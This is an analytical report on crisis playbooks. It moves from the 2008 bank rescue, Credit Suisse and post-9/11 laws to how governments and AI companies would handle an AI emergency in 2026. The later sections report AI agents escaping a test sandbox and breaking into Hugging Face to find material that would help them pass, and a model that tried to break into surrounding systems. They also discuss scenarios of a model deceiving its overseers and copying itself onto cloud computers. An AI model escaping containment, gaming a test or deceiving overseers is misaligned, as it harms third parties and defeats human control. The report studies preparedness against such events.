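The officials had a $500 billion fund in mind. All four options needed a new law, and Swagel saw no chance of getting one while the economy was still growing. Paulson could ask for one only when he and Bernanke could tell Congress that the financial system was close to collapse, and by then it might be too late. Jester, Nason and Norton (2018), who worked on the rescue, add in *Recapitalizing the Banking System* that a refusal from Congress might have set off the collapse.

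The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on September 15. Three days later, Paulson and Bernanke asked congressional leaders for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets, which was the memo's first option. The House of Representatives rejected the bill on September 29 by 228 votes to 205, and the S&P 500 share index fell 8.8% that day. On October 3 the House approved a revised bill by 263 to 171.

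Ten days later, the Treasury told banks that it would instead spend up to $250 billion on stakes in them. One reason was that buying mortgage securities would take too long. There were more than 20,000 different ones, and advisers expected even small test auctions to take until December. The other reason was that buying shares would add more to banks' capital, their cushion against losses, for each dollar spent. If a bank values a security at $60 and the government buys it for $65, the bank's capital rises by only $5. If the government spends the same $65 on shares in the bank, capital rises by $65.

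The switch was legal because the final law also let the treasury secretary buy any other financial instrument if he judged it necessary for financial stability. Jester and colleagues had doubted that buying assets would be enough and had wanted broad powers. Swagel insists that Paulson did intend to buy assets when he asked for the money, but also says Congress would never have approved a bill to buy stakes in banks. Swagel admits that the Treasury explained the change badly and made lawmakers more hostile.

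gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an essay on AI advocacy, says the rescue law grew largely out of a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months before the crisis. This runs two documents together. The three-page bill dates from September 2008, and the spring memo was a list of options. The memo gave officials a rough size for the fund and some alternatives to compare, but they still had to design the purchase of bank stakes in ten days. Their first version would have matched money from private investors, which was useless because hardly anyone was buying bank shares.

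The memo's list of options turned out to be more useful than the option Paulson preferred, which was to buy assets. If Swagel and Kashkari had written up only that plan, officials would have had less to fall back on in October.

### The Federal Reserve in March 2020

Large companies often borrow for a few weeks or months by selling IOUs called commercial paper. Lenders stopped buying it after Lehman failed, so the Fed set up a facility to buy it instead. When Covid-19 shut down much of the economy, the Fed brought back that facility and another from 2008 on the same day (Rugaber, 2020, *Fed launches 2 emergency programs last seen in the Great Recession*). Two more followed within a week.

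| What the Fed supported | First announced | Announced again |
|---|---|---|
| Large securities dealers | March 2008 | March 17, 2020 |
| Money market funds | September 2008 | March 18, 2020 |
| Commercial paper | October 2008 | March 17, 2020 |
| Securities backed by car, student and other loans | November 2008 | March 23, 2020 |

The Fed opened its 2008 commercial paper facility several weeks into the turmoil, but it introduced the 2020 one near the start and charged borrowers more, according to the law firm WilmerHale (2020). Within a week, the Fed also revised the old design by extending the facility to some paper that helps fund cities and states, and to companies that had just lost their top credit rating, according to Covington (2020), another law firm.

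Having a design ready helped the Fed decide what to do faster in 2020, but it did not shorten the wait between announcement and purchases. The Fed began buying commercial paper 20 days after announcing the facility in 2008, and 28 days after in 2020. Deciding faster still matters in a panic, because investors are more willing to lend if they know that the Fed will soon be buying.

By 2020 Bernanke, Paulson and Timothy Geithner, who ran the Fed's New York branch in 2008, had all left office. The Fed still had the contracts and legal work from 2008, and some of the staff who had used them. This is the best example in this report of a plan outlasting the leaders who made it. But the 2008 plan fit unusually well, because the Fed was repeating what it had done before in a market that had frozen in much the same way. It had no such model for buying the bonds of large companies, but officials improvised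 quickly and announced two new facilities for that on March 23, which INGSA's *Established new credit and market liquidity facilities* (2020) describes.

### Credit Suisse

After 2008, governments agreed to plan for the *resolution* of the largest banks, which means managing a failed bank so that its essential services continue and its investors, rather than taxpayers, take the losses. Swiss law required this planning for Credit Suisse, the country's second-largest bank. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had given the bank full marks for this planning months before its rescue in March 2023, according to Al Arabiya English's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023).

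The plan for Credit Suisse was ready on Sunday, March 19. FINMA would have wiped out the shareholders, turned more than 50 billion Swiss francs of the bank's bonds into new shares, and appointed new managers. The central bank would have offered up to 100 billion francs in loans, and the bank would have opened on Monday with capital equal to about 44% of its risk-weighted assets. The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), a review by the international body that sets standards for handling bank failures, found that the foreign regulators involved were ready to support the plan.

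The Swiss authorities instead arranged for UBS, the larger Swiss bank, to take over Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs in UBS shares. The government promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses on certain assets after UBS had borne the first 5 billion. Holders of one class of Credit Suisse bonds lost about 16 billion francs.

The authorities' main reason was that Credit Suisse had lost its customers' trust. FINMA (2023) attributes this to repeated scandals and management errors, and the bank still met its capital requirements while customers were withdrawing their money. Customers might have kept leaving even if the bank had more capital, as long as it kept the same name. Officials also feared that converting so many bonds, days after several American banks had failed, would spread panic. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, did not want Switzerland to be the first country to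 try closing a global bank, according to BusinessLIVE (2023).

Some evidence suggests that officials overestimated the danger. The Financial Stability Board interviewed 13 large investors, who said the market had expected resolution. Most of the people a Swiss expert group interviewed thought a global crisis was much less likely than the finance ministry and the central bank did. But the investors gave their views in July, when markets were calm, and none of them would have been responsible if the plan had failed.

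The Financial Stability Board concludes that the system of planning is sound because it gave the Swiss a workable alternative to the merger. The Board is defending its own standards, but the planning did help. Officials used parts of it, including a draft law on emergency loans, and could tell Credit Suisse's chairman that he had to accept the merger or see the bank wound up. No one knows whether resolution would have worked. FINMA says it would have gone ahead with resolution if the merger talks had failed. But the Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) could not establish what the authorities would have done, and found that they had apparently not agreed on a Plan B.

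The merger of UBS and Credit Suisse was also planned in advance. The head of the Swiss central bank had sounded out UBS's chairman in October 2022, and by mid-January Credit Suisse had named four possible buyers and assembled the data they would need. Swiss leaders had several plans and chose the one that seemed least experimental, much as Kennedy did over Cuba.

In both 2008 and 2023, officials worried that visible preparation would cause the panic they were preparing for. The Swiss government considered passing the law on emergency loans in November 2022 but held back, partly because Credit Suisse feared the market's reaction. Keller-Sutter's predecessor gave the cabinet only spoken briefings, to prevent leaks. When she took over in January, he told her the bank was stable. The cabinet first heard the costs and consequences of every option on March 18, the day before the deal. Ministers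 with one day to consider an unprecedented step are likely to prefer a merger, which they already understand.

They may not have that choice again. The expert group warned that no other large Swiss bank could take over UBS, according to finews.asia's *Financial Market Experts Want Finma to Have More Power*.

### Old proposals after September 11

The political scientist John Kingdon explained in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why some proposals wait for years and then pass within weeks. He described three streams that mostly run separately: problems that catch the public's attention, proposals that specialists develop, and political conditions such as the public mood. A policy window opens when the three come together. People who have been promoting a proposal then present it as the answer to the new problem, even if they wrote it for a different one.

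President Bush signed the PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The law made it easier for investigators to follow a suspect from one phone to another and to collect records of internet use. The Justice Department had sought several such powers in the 1990s without success, and gabsherm describes these earlier proposals as the backbone of the law. Congress set some of the new powers to expire at the end of 2005 but later renewed most of them.

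A government commission had also proposed a homeland security agency in early 2001. Bush at first resisted creating a new department, and Congress did not pass the law establishing it until November 2002.

The attacks also revived an older aim, removing Saddam Hussein from power in Iraq. A 1998 law had made this official American policy, and that year Donald Rumsfeld and Paul Wolfowitz signed a public letter calling for it. By 2001 they were the two most senior civilians at the Pentagon. The 9/11 Commission reported that Rumsfeld raised the idea of striking Iraq on the afternoon of the attacks and that Wolfowitz argued for it four days later. Bush chose to deal with Afghanistan first, but in November he asked Rumsfeld about the war plan for Iraq. American forces invaded Iraq in March 2003.

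The Commission found no evidence that Iraq had helped al-Qaeda carry out the attacks. The administration argued for war mainly by claiming that Iraq possessed banned weapons, but inspectors never found the stockpiles it had described. The plan had almost no fit as a response to September 11, but its supporters held high office and had believed in it for years. This matches the case in the report's opening model where adopting a plan makes things worse.

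### Should advocates write playbooks too?

Some people who campaign on the risks of AI argue from these cases that leaders in a severe crisis have no time to think, so they apply what they already know. Bernanke had studied the Great Depression for decades before 2008, and Anthony Fauci had fought epidemics for more than 30 years before Covid-19. They conclude that campaigners should expect a moment like February 2020, when a subject that few politicians follow is about to become the most important one in the country.

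On this view, every organisation concerned with AI should keep a runbook, a list of specific tasks that its staff can start at once in a crisis. The runbook would cover the one to three crises the organisation thinks most likely, and the organisation would revise it twice a year. Staff would also do the groundwork each task requires, such as getting to know the aide who briefs a committee chair if one of the tasks is to call that aide. Some organisations reportedly found this kind of planning useful after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

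Others have considered what the public would demand just after a disaster, such as an AI system releasing a virus that kills hundreds of people. They fear that governments would restrict the release of AI models but let companies keep training more powerful ones in private, where outsiders would learn less about them. Some campaigners reply that such limits would still help, because companies that cannot sell their models will attract less investment. Some also worry that a wave of hacking with freely available models would lead politicians to ban those models and ignore the danger of losing control of more advanced ones. Campaigners who disagree about such measures now would have little time to resolve their disagreements in a crisis.

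gabsherm proposes similar preparation: proposals short enough to anchor a negotiation, long relationships with legislative staff, and clear descriptions of the problem that officials have seen before the crisis.

The claim that leaders have no time to think is too strong. American officials replaced their main plan for the banks within ten days of the law's approval. Congress took 14 months to create the Department of Homeland Security. gabsherm links a law on reporting cyberattacks to the SolarWinds hack, but that law passed in 2022, more than a year after the hack. A campaigner who arrived with a good draft a month after the hack would still have had plenty of time.

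The claim that people matter more than documents is truer of decisions than of laws. Congress can pass a clause that someone wrote years earlier, so the text has value. A minister deciding what to do with a failing bank depends more on whom she trusts and what she understands. Paulson, Bernanke and both people who wrote the memo were still in their jobs when the crisis came in 2008, whereas most of the Trump officials who had rehearsed for a pandemic in 2017 were gone by 2020. In the Credit Suisse crisis, the documents were almost complete, but the Swiss finance minister had held the post for less than three months.

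Campaigners don't make the decisions, so a runbook written for them needs someone in office who will take up its proposals. gabsherm acknowledges that all three of the essay's American examples, the bank rescue, the PATRIOT Act and the cyber law, came from relationships inside government. Career officials may be better contacts than ministers because they are more likely to still be there when the crisis comes.

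These examples are also all successes, so they cannot show how often a prepared proposal fails. After a gunman killed 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, supporters of gun control had bills ready and the support of much of the public. But the following April, the Senate blocked a ban on assault weapons and wider background checks.

### Wrong scenarios and false alarms

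Campaigners who recommend runbooks admit they will probably guess the wrong crisis, but say an imperfect plan is better than none. That is true of a list of contacts, which would be useful in almost any crisis, but less clearly true of a detailed demand. Like the supporters of war with Iraq, a group that has spent two years promoting a ban on one kind of AI model has a strong motive to see the next disaster as a reason for the policy it already wanted, whatever caused the disaster.

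The Treasury's experience suggests that officials should prepare several options and ask for powers broad enough to let them change course. The risk is that broad powers can be used in unexpected ways. The clause that let officials buy stakes in banks also let them rescue car makers, which few people had in mind when the House voted. Expiry dates are one safeguard, but lawmakers may extend them, as they did with the PATRIOT Act.

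False alarms are the other danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group gains 60 units of influence by acting in the first days of a real crisis rather than waiting until everyone agrees there is one. If it acts and no crisis follows, it loses 40 units because officials take it less seriously next time. The group should then act early only if the chance of a real crisis is above 40%, since 0.4 × 60 and 0.6 × 40 are both 24. Quiet steps, such as updating a draft or calling a contact, might lose it only 2 units in a false alarm, so they are worth taking when the chance is above about 3%.

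A runbook could therefore have separate triggers for private preparation and public demands. A false alarm also harms other groups working for the same cause, so one organisation acting alone may speak out too readily. Supporters of runbooks think most groups will instead start too late, for fear of embarrassment. Paulson's case gives some support to this view, since he waited until the crisis was obvious before asking Congress for money, and the House still voted no the first time.

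## What plans do governments have for an AI crisis?

In September 2008, Henry Paulson knew which law he needed and that only Congress could pass it. Governments facing an AI crisis would be less sure which powers they lacked and who could grant them. By November 2026, China had extended its general emergency system to AI, the European Union had required some AI companies to report serious incidents, and the United States and China had agreed to warn each other about their own serious incidents. Much of the rest is still only proposed. The table shows who would act under the existing arrangements.

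| | Who can declare an emergency | Who would lead | Power over AI companies | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Governments at each level | The State Council in the worst cases, with several AI regulators | Broad | Restricted one AI agent in early 2026 |
| EU | Mostly member states | Member states; the EU's AI Office receives companies' reports | Fines and orders to withdraw a model | Enforcement began in August 2026 |
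| US | The president | Unsettled | No federal duty to report incidents | Two exercises on AI and cybersecurity in 2024 |
| UK | Ministers | A committee of ministers and officials, COBR | Temporary emergency regulations | Ministers used other laws for Covid-19 |
| US–China channel | Not public | Not public | None | Not yet open |

### China

Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs of trouble, response, and rebuilding. Officials have used this system for natural disasters, serious accidents and epidemics. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how it came to cover AI. In February 2025, a new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers to monitor and prevent. In September 2025, TC260,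 a national standards committee, issued emergency guidelines for companies that run generative AI services.

The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and set out what a company should do in each phase. For example, it should monitor its models' inputs and outputs, act quickly when something goes wrong, and review its response afterwards. The guidelines are official, but companies have no legal duty to follow them. Zhang and colleagues also note that China's existing AI rules mostly target harmful content and security flaws, not catastrophes.

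Zhang and colleagues propose filling the first two phases with if-then commitments. Regulators would require these from companies, along with tests for dangerous abilities. They compare this approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Their proposal would therefore do more to prevent a crisis than to help officials already in one.

China had a small test in early 2026, when OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer, spread through technology companies and local governments. The national computer emergency team warned that it could misinterpret an instruction and delete emails or important data. Central regulators quickly restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. It is much harder for a government to stop a system running on computers it does not control than to remove software from its own offices.

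It is less clear who would lead. In the opinion article *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin (2026) point out that China has no central body specialising in AI safety, and that its cyberspace regulator, industry ministry, planning commission and science ministry all oversee AI. In a crisis, Chinese officials would probably have enough legal power but might lose time working out which of them should use it.

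### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Under the EU's AI Act, companies with the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives companies that sign it two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Reporting an incident does not count as admitting wrongdoing, which removes one reason to keep quiet.

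The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. This gives it strong control over products sold in Europe, but would do little against a stolen model that criminals run elsewhere. Member states would still have to manage any damage to hospitals or power grids. The EU's rules therefore give officials information and some control over companies, but not a plan for responding to a crisis.

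The UK can use its general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets ministers make temporary regulations if an emergency threatens serious harm, such as by cutting off energy or communications, and existing law is not enough. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30. Ministers have not used these powers, even during Covid-19, when they relied on other laws.

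The UK also has more expertise in testing AI than most countries. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of its AI Security Institute at almost $90 million, compared with $15 million for the American equivalent. The institute studies and tests models but is not a regulator, so in a crisis it could advise ministers but could not give companies orders.

### The United States

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House promised to add AI to the government's playbooks for cyber incidents and to require agencies' security chiefs to consult officials responsible for AI. The playbooks guide federal civilian agencies when someone breaks into their networks, so even a thorough revision would help mainly with incidents inside government. It would not settle what to do if a private company lost control of a model.

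More than a year later, officials were still working on that larger question. On October 4, 2026, President Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force, named for his administration's preferred term for AI, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until February 2027, to make recommendations. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton's priorities include how companies report incidents and how government and industry respond. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the task force will consider whether the law should require companies to tell the government about security breaches and hacking.

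Lee and Hedlin say that no federal law now specifically requires AI companies to report incidents, and that bills to require it have stalled in Congress. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September sets no deadlines for reporting. California requires large AI developers to report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and from January 2027 New York will require reports within 72 hours. State officials could therefore learn of an AI crisis before federal officials had a legal right to the same information.

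Clayton's task force is not a regulator and cannot enforce its recommendations. The Justice Department has its own task force, described in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), but its job is to coordinate investigations and lawsuits. Declaring a national emergency gives a president many specific powers, but Congress wrote them with other dangers in mind, and it is unclear whether any would let him order a company to shut down a model. When Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications during testing, Clayton says officials told the company to help the affected organisations fix their systems, but that approach depends on the company's cooperation.

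### A line between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche on why it might help. If one country's AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in the other, he wrote, it is unclear how either government would show that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

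The channel was still unfinished two months later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech quoted in Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026) that the two countries were creating it so each could quickly tell the other about serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

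Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. On the day of the meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the details of the channel were still to be settled and Trump had rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI.

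Even a finished channel could fail for lack of information, because each government can warn the other only about incidents it knows of. Lee and Hedlin argue that companies in both countries do not currently provide the information the channel would need.

Officials might also refuse to use a hotline. China suspended a military hotline with the United States in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore it, but UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that they have had little contact through it since. China closed the hotline when tension was high, which is when an AI accident would be easiest to mistake for an attack.

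### How would a government find out?

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, made an early attempt to work out what the US government would need. They chose three threats: an AI system that escapes human control, a foreign actor that steals a powerful model, and users who bypass a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. For each threat, they wrote a plausible scenario, asked how officials would detect the danger and respond, and listed the gaps.

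In the loss-of-control scenario, a company uses a new model to make its own AI research about ten times faster. Tests suggest that the model is nearly able to deceive the scientists who oversee it, although it generally behaves like a helpful assistant. The company keeps using it because it fears that a less careful rival will get ahead. Some worried employees want to warn the government, but they don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

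Several of the paper's ten recommendations would help those employees. The government would run a hotline staffed by people who understand both AI and national security, interview company staff regularly, and place auditors inside the companies. Other recommendations resemble an ordinary playbook, including written plans with triggers, regular drills, and a clear division of responsibility between agencies.

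Wasil and colleagues base their case on assumptions about AI that many researchers dispute, such as that AI systems could develop goals their makers did not intend. They reply that a threat only has to be plausible to justify preparing for it. That argument is persuasive for a hotline, which costs little and could also take calls about stolen models or biological weapons. Auditors inside companies cost more and would see trade secrets, so the case for them depends more on how likely the threat is.

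### Showing each other the plans

Even if every organisation has a plan, the plans may not work together. Mengesha, who proposed the registry of crisis plans, calls this a coordination gap. He wants AI companies, cloud providers and regulators to practise "note-exchange", sharing the thresholds at which they would act and how they would decide what to do.

Suppose an AI company suspects its model has copied itself onto rented computers. The company plans to wait until the cloud provider confirms this. The provider plans to investigate customers' accounts only if the government orders it to, and the government plans to give that order only once the company is sure. Each plan is reasonable by itself, but if all three are followed, nobody acts. The three organizations could discover the problem by reading one another's plans, and fix it by agreeing that the provider will investigate at the company's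 request.

Mengesha thinks organisations prepare too little because those that do bear the burden themselves while everyone shares the benefit. A vague plan also leaves a company more room to bargain with regulators. He suggests rewarding good plans, for instance with access to public computing or a better chance of government contracts.

International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and nuclear regulators share a scale for rating accidents. But those systems developed over decades, and Mengesha argues that AI governance cannot wait for disasters to reveal the same lessons.

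The smallest useful version would need only scenarios, some willing participants, a body to review their plans and regular tabletop exercises. It would not need a treaty or agreement on how likely each danger is. Mengesha admits that organisations might file plans they cannot or will not carry out, which are what Clarke calls fantasy documents. They might also treat filing a plan as preparation enough. Still, the proposal looks worth the effort, because people can find a circle like the one in the example without predicting which crisis will come.

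### Treaties drafted in advance

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that the United States and China will accept binding rules before a crisis. They want governments to draft "off-the-shelf" agreements now and adopt them after a crisis. Much of their advice is therefore about using the political opening a crisis creates, and less is about the first hours of an emergency.

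Such an agreement would need a fixed core that sets out its scope and main duties. Negotiators could add or remove other parts to suit the crisis, and existing institutions would enforce the agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to cut the use of hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigeration. American officials had led work on a full draft years before enough countries supported it. This example supports having a text ready, but countries negotiated the amendment over years rather than in the aftermath of a sudden disaster.

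The paper also compares three crises.

| Crisis | What existed beforehand | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 group of large economies | New capital rules for banks and the Financial Stability Board |
| WannaCry cyberattack, 2017 | A new cybersecurity centre in the UK, but no international body in charge | Reforms in the UK, but few international ones |
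| Covid-19 | A World Health Organization that could not enforce its advice | Separate national responses and a weak pandemic agreement |

WannaCry was malicious software that locked files and demanded payment. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and affected over a third of England's hospital trusts. Although the UK's National Cyber Security Centre was new, its technical reputation helped it coordinate the response.

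Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if it harms all the major powers, has a clear cause, and falls in a field with trusted experts and existing institutions. This is plausible, but they chose their three cases to differ from one another, so it is hard to tell which condition mattered most. Covid-19 harmed every major power but led to little agreement, so shared harm is evidently not enough.

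Their proposals for action at home are closer to a playbook. Governments would pass emergency powers that take effect after an agreed trigger. Officials could then quickly demand data from companies and temporarily restrict an AI system's operation, subject to court scrutiny and strict transparency rules. This would fill the gap in American law and give British ministers something more specific than their general powers. But these powers carry the same risks of misuse and false alarms as the power to shut data centres.

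### What simulated crises have found

Officials have rehearsed the more familiar kinds of AI incident. In June 2024, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held a four-hour tabletop exercise on a security incident involving an AI system, with more than 50 experts from government and industry. That exercise and a second one later that year led to a playbook, published in January 2025, for sharing information about such incidents. Companies can choose whether to share anything under it.

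A loss of control over AI is much harder to rehearse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation held in Washington in April 2025, alongside a conference for people from government, industry, universities and think tanks. Participants played the CIA, the State Department and China, among others. They began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. Later they had to deal with signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and a report that China might have developed AI as generally capable as people.

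The teams struggled to verify the intelligence, choose a proportionate response and coordinate between agencies. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. He also doubted that anyone could write one that covered every threat.

Huang's first remark is one person's impression, and the organisers did not report how well the teams performed or compare them with teams that had a plan. His second remark is a stronger argument against a complete manual than against a short playbook. With a playbook, the teams would have had the same trouble verifying intelligence, but they might have spent less time deciding who should verify it.

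### What if it looks like an ordinary failure?

An AI crisis could begin with a website going down or an intruder in a company's network. Technicians routinely deal with both, and they might restore the system without asking whether an AI was responsible. A government could then have a good plan for losing control of an AI and never activate it.

The 2026 hacks by OpenAI's agents make this worry more realistic, because an AI agent can break into a website much as a person would. Mengesha adds that even experts would find some cases ambiguous, such as a model that has copied itself out of a company's systems but cannot improve itself.

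A partial solution is to base a plan's triggers on harm, whatever caused it, as the energy ministry's blackout plan does. Responders can sometimes contain an attack without knowing who is behind it. During WannaCry, a security researcher stopped the spread on the first day by registering a web address that the malware was checking, long before governments formally blamed North Korea.

But visible harm may come late. Suppose an AI system is spreading and the number of computers it controls doubles every day. The EU's deadlines for reporting the two kinds of incident described above are two days and five days, by which time the system would control four times and 32 times as many computers. A company can act before it reports, but other countries and companies would not yet know to look for the same problem.

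Staff at AI companies and cloud providers are the people most likely to notice a problem early, which is the best argument for hotlines and a legal duty to report. Both depend on someone recognising that something is wrong. In Wasil and colleagues' scenario, the testers did not think they could tell whether the model was planning to deceive them.

Governments could also have officials make a quick check after any serious outage or intrusion with no clear cause. Officials would only ask the main AI companies and cloud providers whether they had seen anything unusual. If there were 500 such incidents a year, and each check took three officials two hours, the checks would take 3,000 hours, or about two full-time jobs. Almost every check would find nothing, but a false alarm would take up only a few hours of staff time, whereas shutting down a data centre by mistake could cut off thousands of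 businesses.

The cause of an incident matters more when another country is involved. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that disputes over the origin of Covid-19 damaged international cooperation, and they want allied experts to investigate AI incidents together and publish a shared account. That could take weeks, and a government that thinks it is under attack may not wait that long. The channel between Washington and Beijing should therefore cover suspected AI incidents as well as confirmed ones, because waiting for confirmation would probably open it too late.

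## Did AI companies follow their own plans in the incidents of 2026?

Staff at AI companies will probably notice trouble before any government does, so the companies' own plans matter a lot. By 2026 the leading developers had two kinds of plan. A *safety framework* consists mainly of if-then commitments: if a model reaches a stated level of ability, the company will apply certain safeguards or stop. An *incident response plan* is closer to an ordinary crisis playbook and covers how staff should assess, contain and report something that has already gone wrong.

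### Promises tied to a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level would make existing kinds of attack much easier, and OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could make an unprecedented kind of harm possible, so OpenAI promises safeguards during development too, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. Senior management can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees management's decisions.

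OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the main parts of a playbook, but its trigger is harder to observe than a blackout. A utility's customers without power can be counted, but OpenAI has to judge what a model could do and how much risk remains after safeguards. A critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the standard for safeguards at the High level "super vague". Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches its thresholds, which leaves a margin in case the tests underestimate the model.

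### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in 2023 to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that pledge in a new version of its policy, effective February 24, 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one careful company stopped while others continued. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and the company that had paused would be less able to do safety research on the most advanced models. If a rival with weaker safeguards were going to build an equally dangerous model two months later, a pause by Anthropic would delay the danger by two months and leave a less careful company in front.

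Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, worried that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. The condition about competitors could also mean that no company ever has to pause, because if several release similar models within months of each other, none may have a significant lead. Similarly, in the last section, the AI company, the cloud provider and the government each waited for another to act.

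OpenAI has a narrower exception of this kind. It may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, but only if relaxing them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

Anthropic changed its plan openly, which is better than leaving in place a promise it did not intend to keep. But a pledge to pause is valuable to outsiders mainly because the company might keep it even when pausing is expensive. If the company can rewrite the pledge at that point, outsiders should not rely on it much.

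In August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Four days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes the apparent reversal, since Anthropic had traditionally been more cautious in public.

### OpenAI's pause over Astra

OpenAI first warned about Astra, an unreleased model, on August 7 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The night before, it had concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on protected targets given only a general goal.

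Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. The written commitment is stricter, since at the Critical level OpenAI is supposed to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

| What OpenAI wrote in 2025 | What it did in 2026 |
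|---|---|
| Start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold | Tightened security and expanded testing by August 7 |
| Halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards | Paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements |
| Expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level | Was still planning the update on August 18 |
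| Keep the risk low enough during development | Restarted its largest training run on August 28, under new requirements |

One possible defence of OpenAI's partial pause is that "cannot rule out" is not a finding that the model has crossed the threshold. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written mainly to meet legal requirements, says the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out.

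The better defence is that OpenAI had by then specified the controls it needed, so it had to stop only the work that fell short of them. Outsiders cannot check this, because in the 2025 framework OpenAI promised to write a Critical standard but did not include one.

The trigger therefore worked, since OpenAI acted and told the public within a day. Its leaders then chose a milder action than the strictest reading of their plan required, as Kennedy did with his military options over Cuba. They had a good reason to avoid a complete halt, because it would also have stopped safety research on Astra. OpenAI gave that research priority when it moved work into more secure environments. The missing update is harder to excuse, because the point of writing the standard early was to avoid deciding what counted as safe enough while an expensive model was waiting.

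OpenAI also took steps that the framework did not spell out. After the break-in at Hugging Face described below, it paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The framework required OpenAI only to review its safeguards if they seemed not to be working. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that by July 20 the company had also paused internal access to another model, which had failed in ways that existing tests missed.

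The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* doubted that the restraint would last under commercial pressure. On September 1, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI formally classed Astra as Critical and declared its safeguards good enough for release. As evidence, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In another test, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

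Those are large improvements on OpenAI's own tests. But the framework sets no passing score, so nobody outside the company can tell whether 91.5% was enough, or whether OpenAI would have waited longer if the result had been 80%.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for material that would help them pass.

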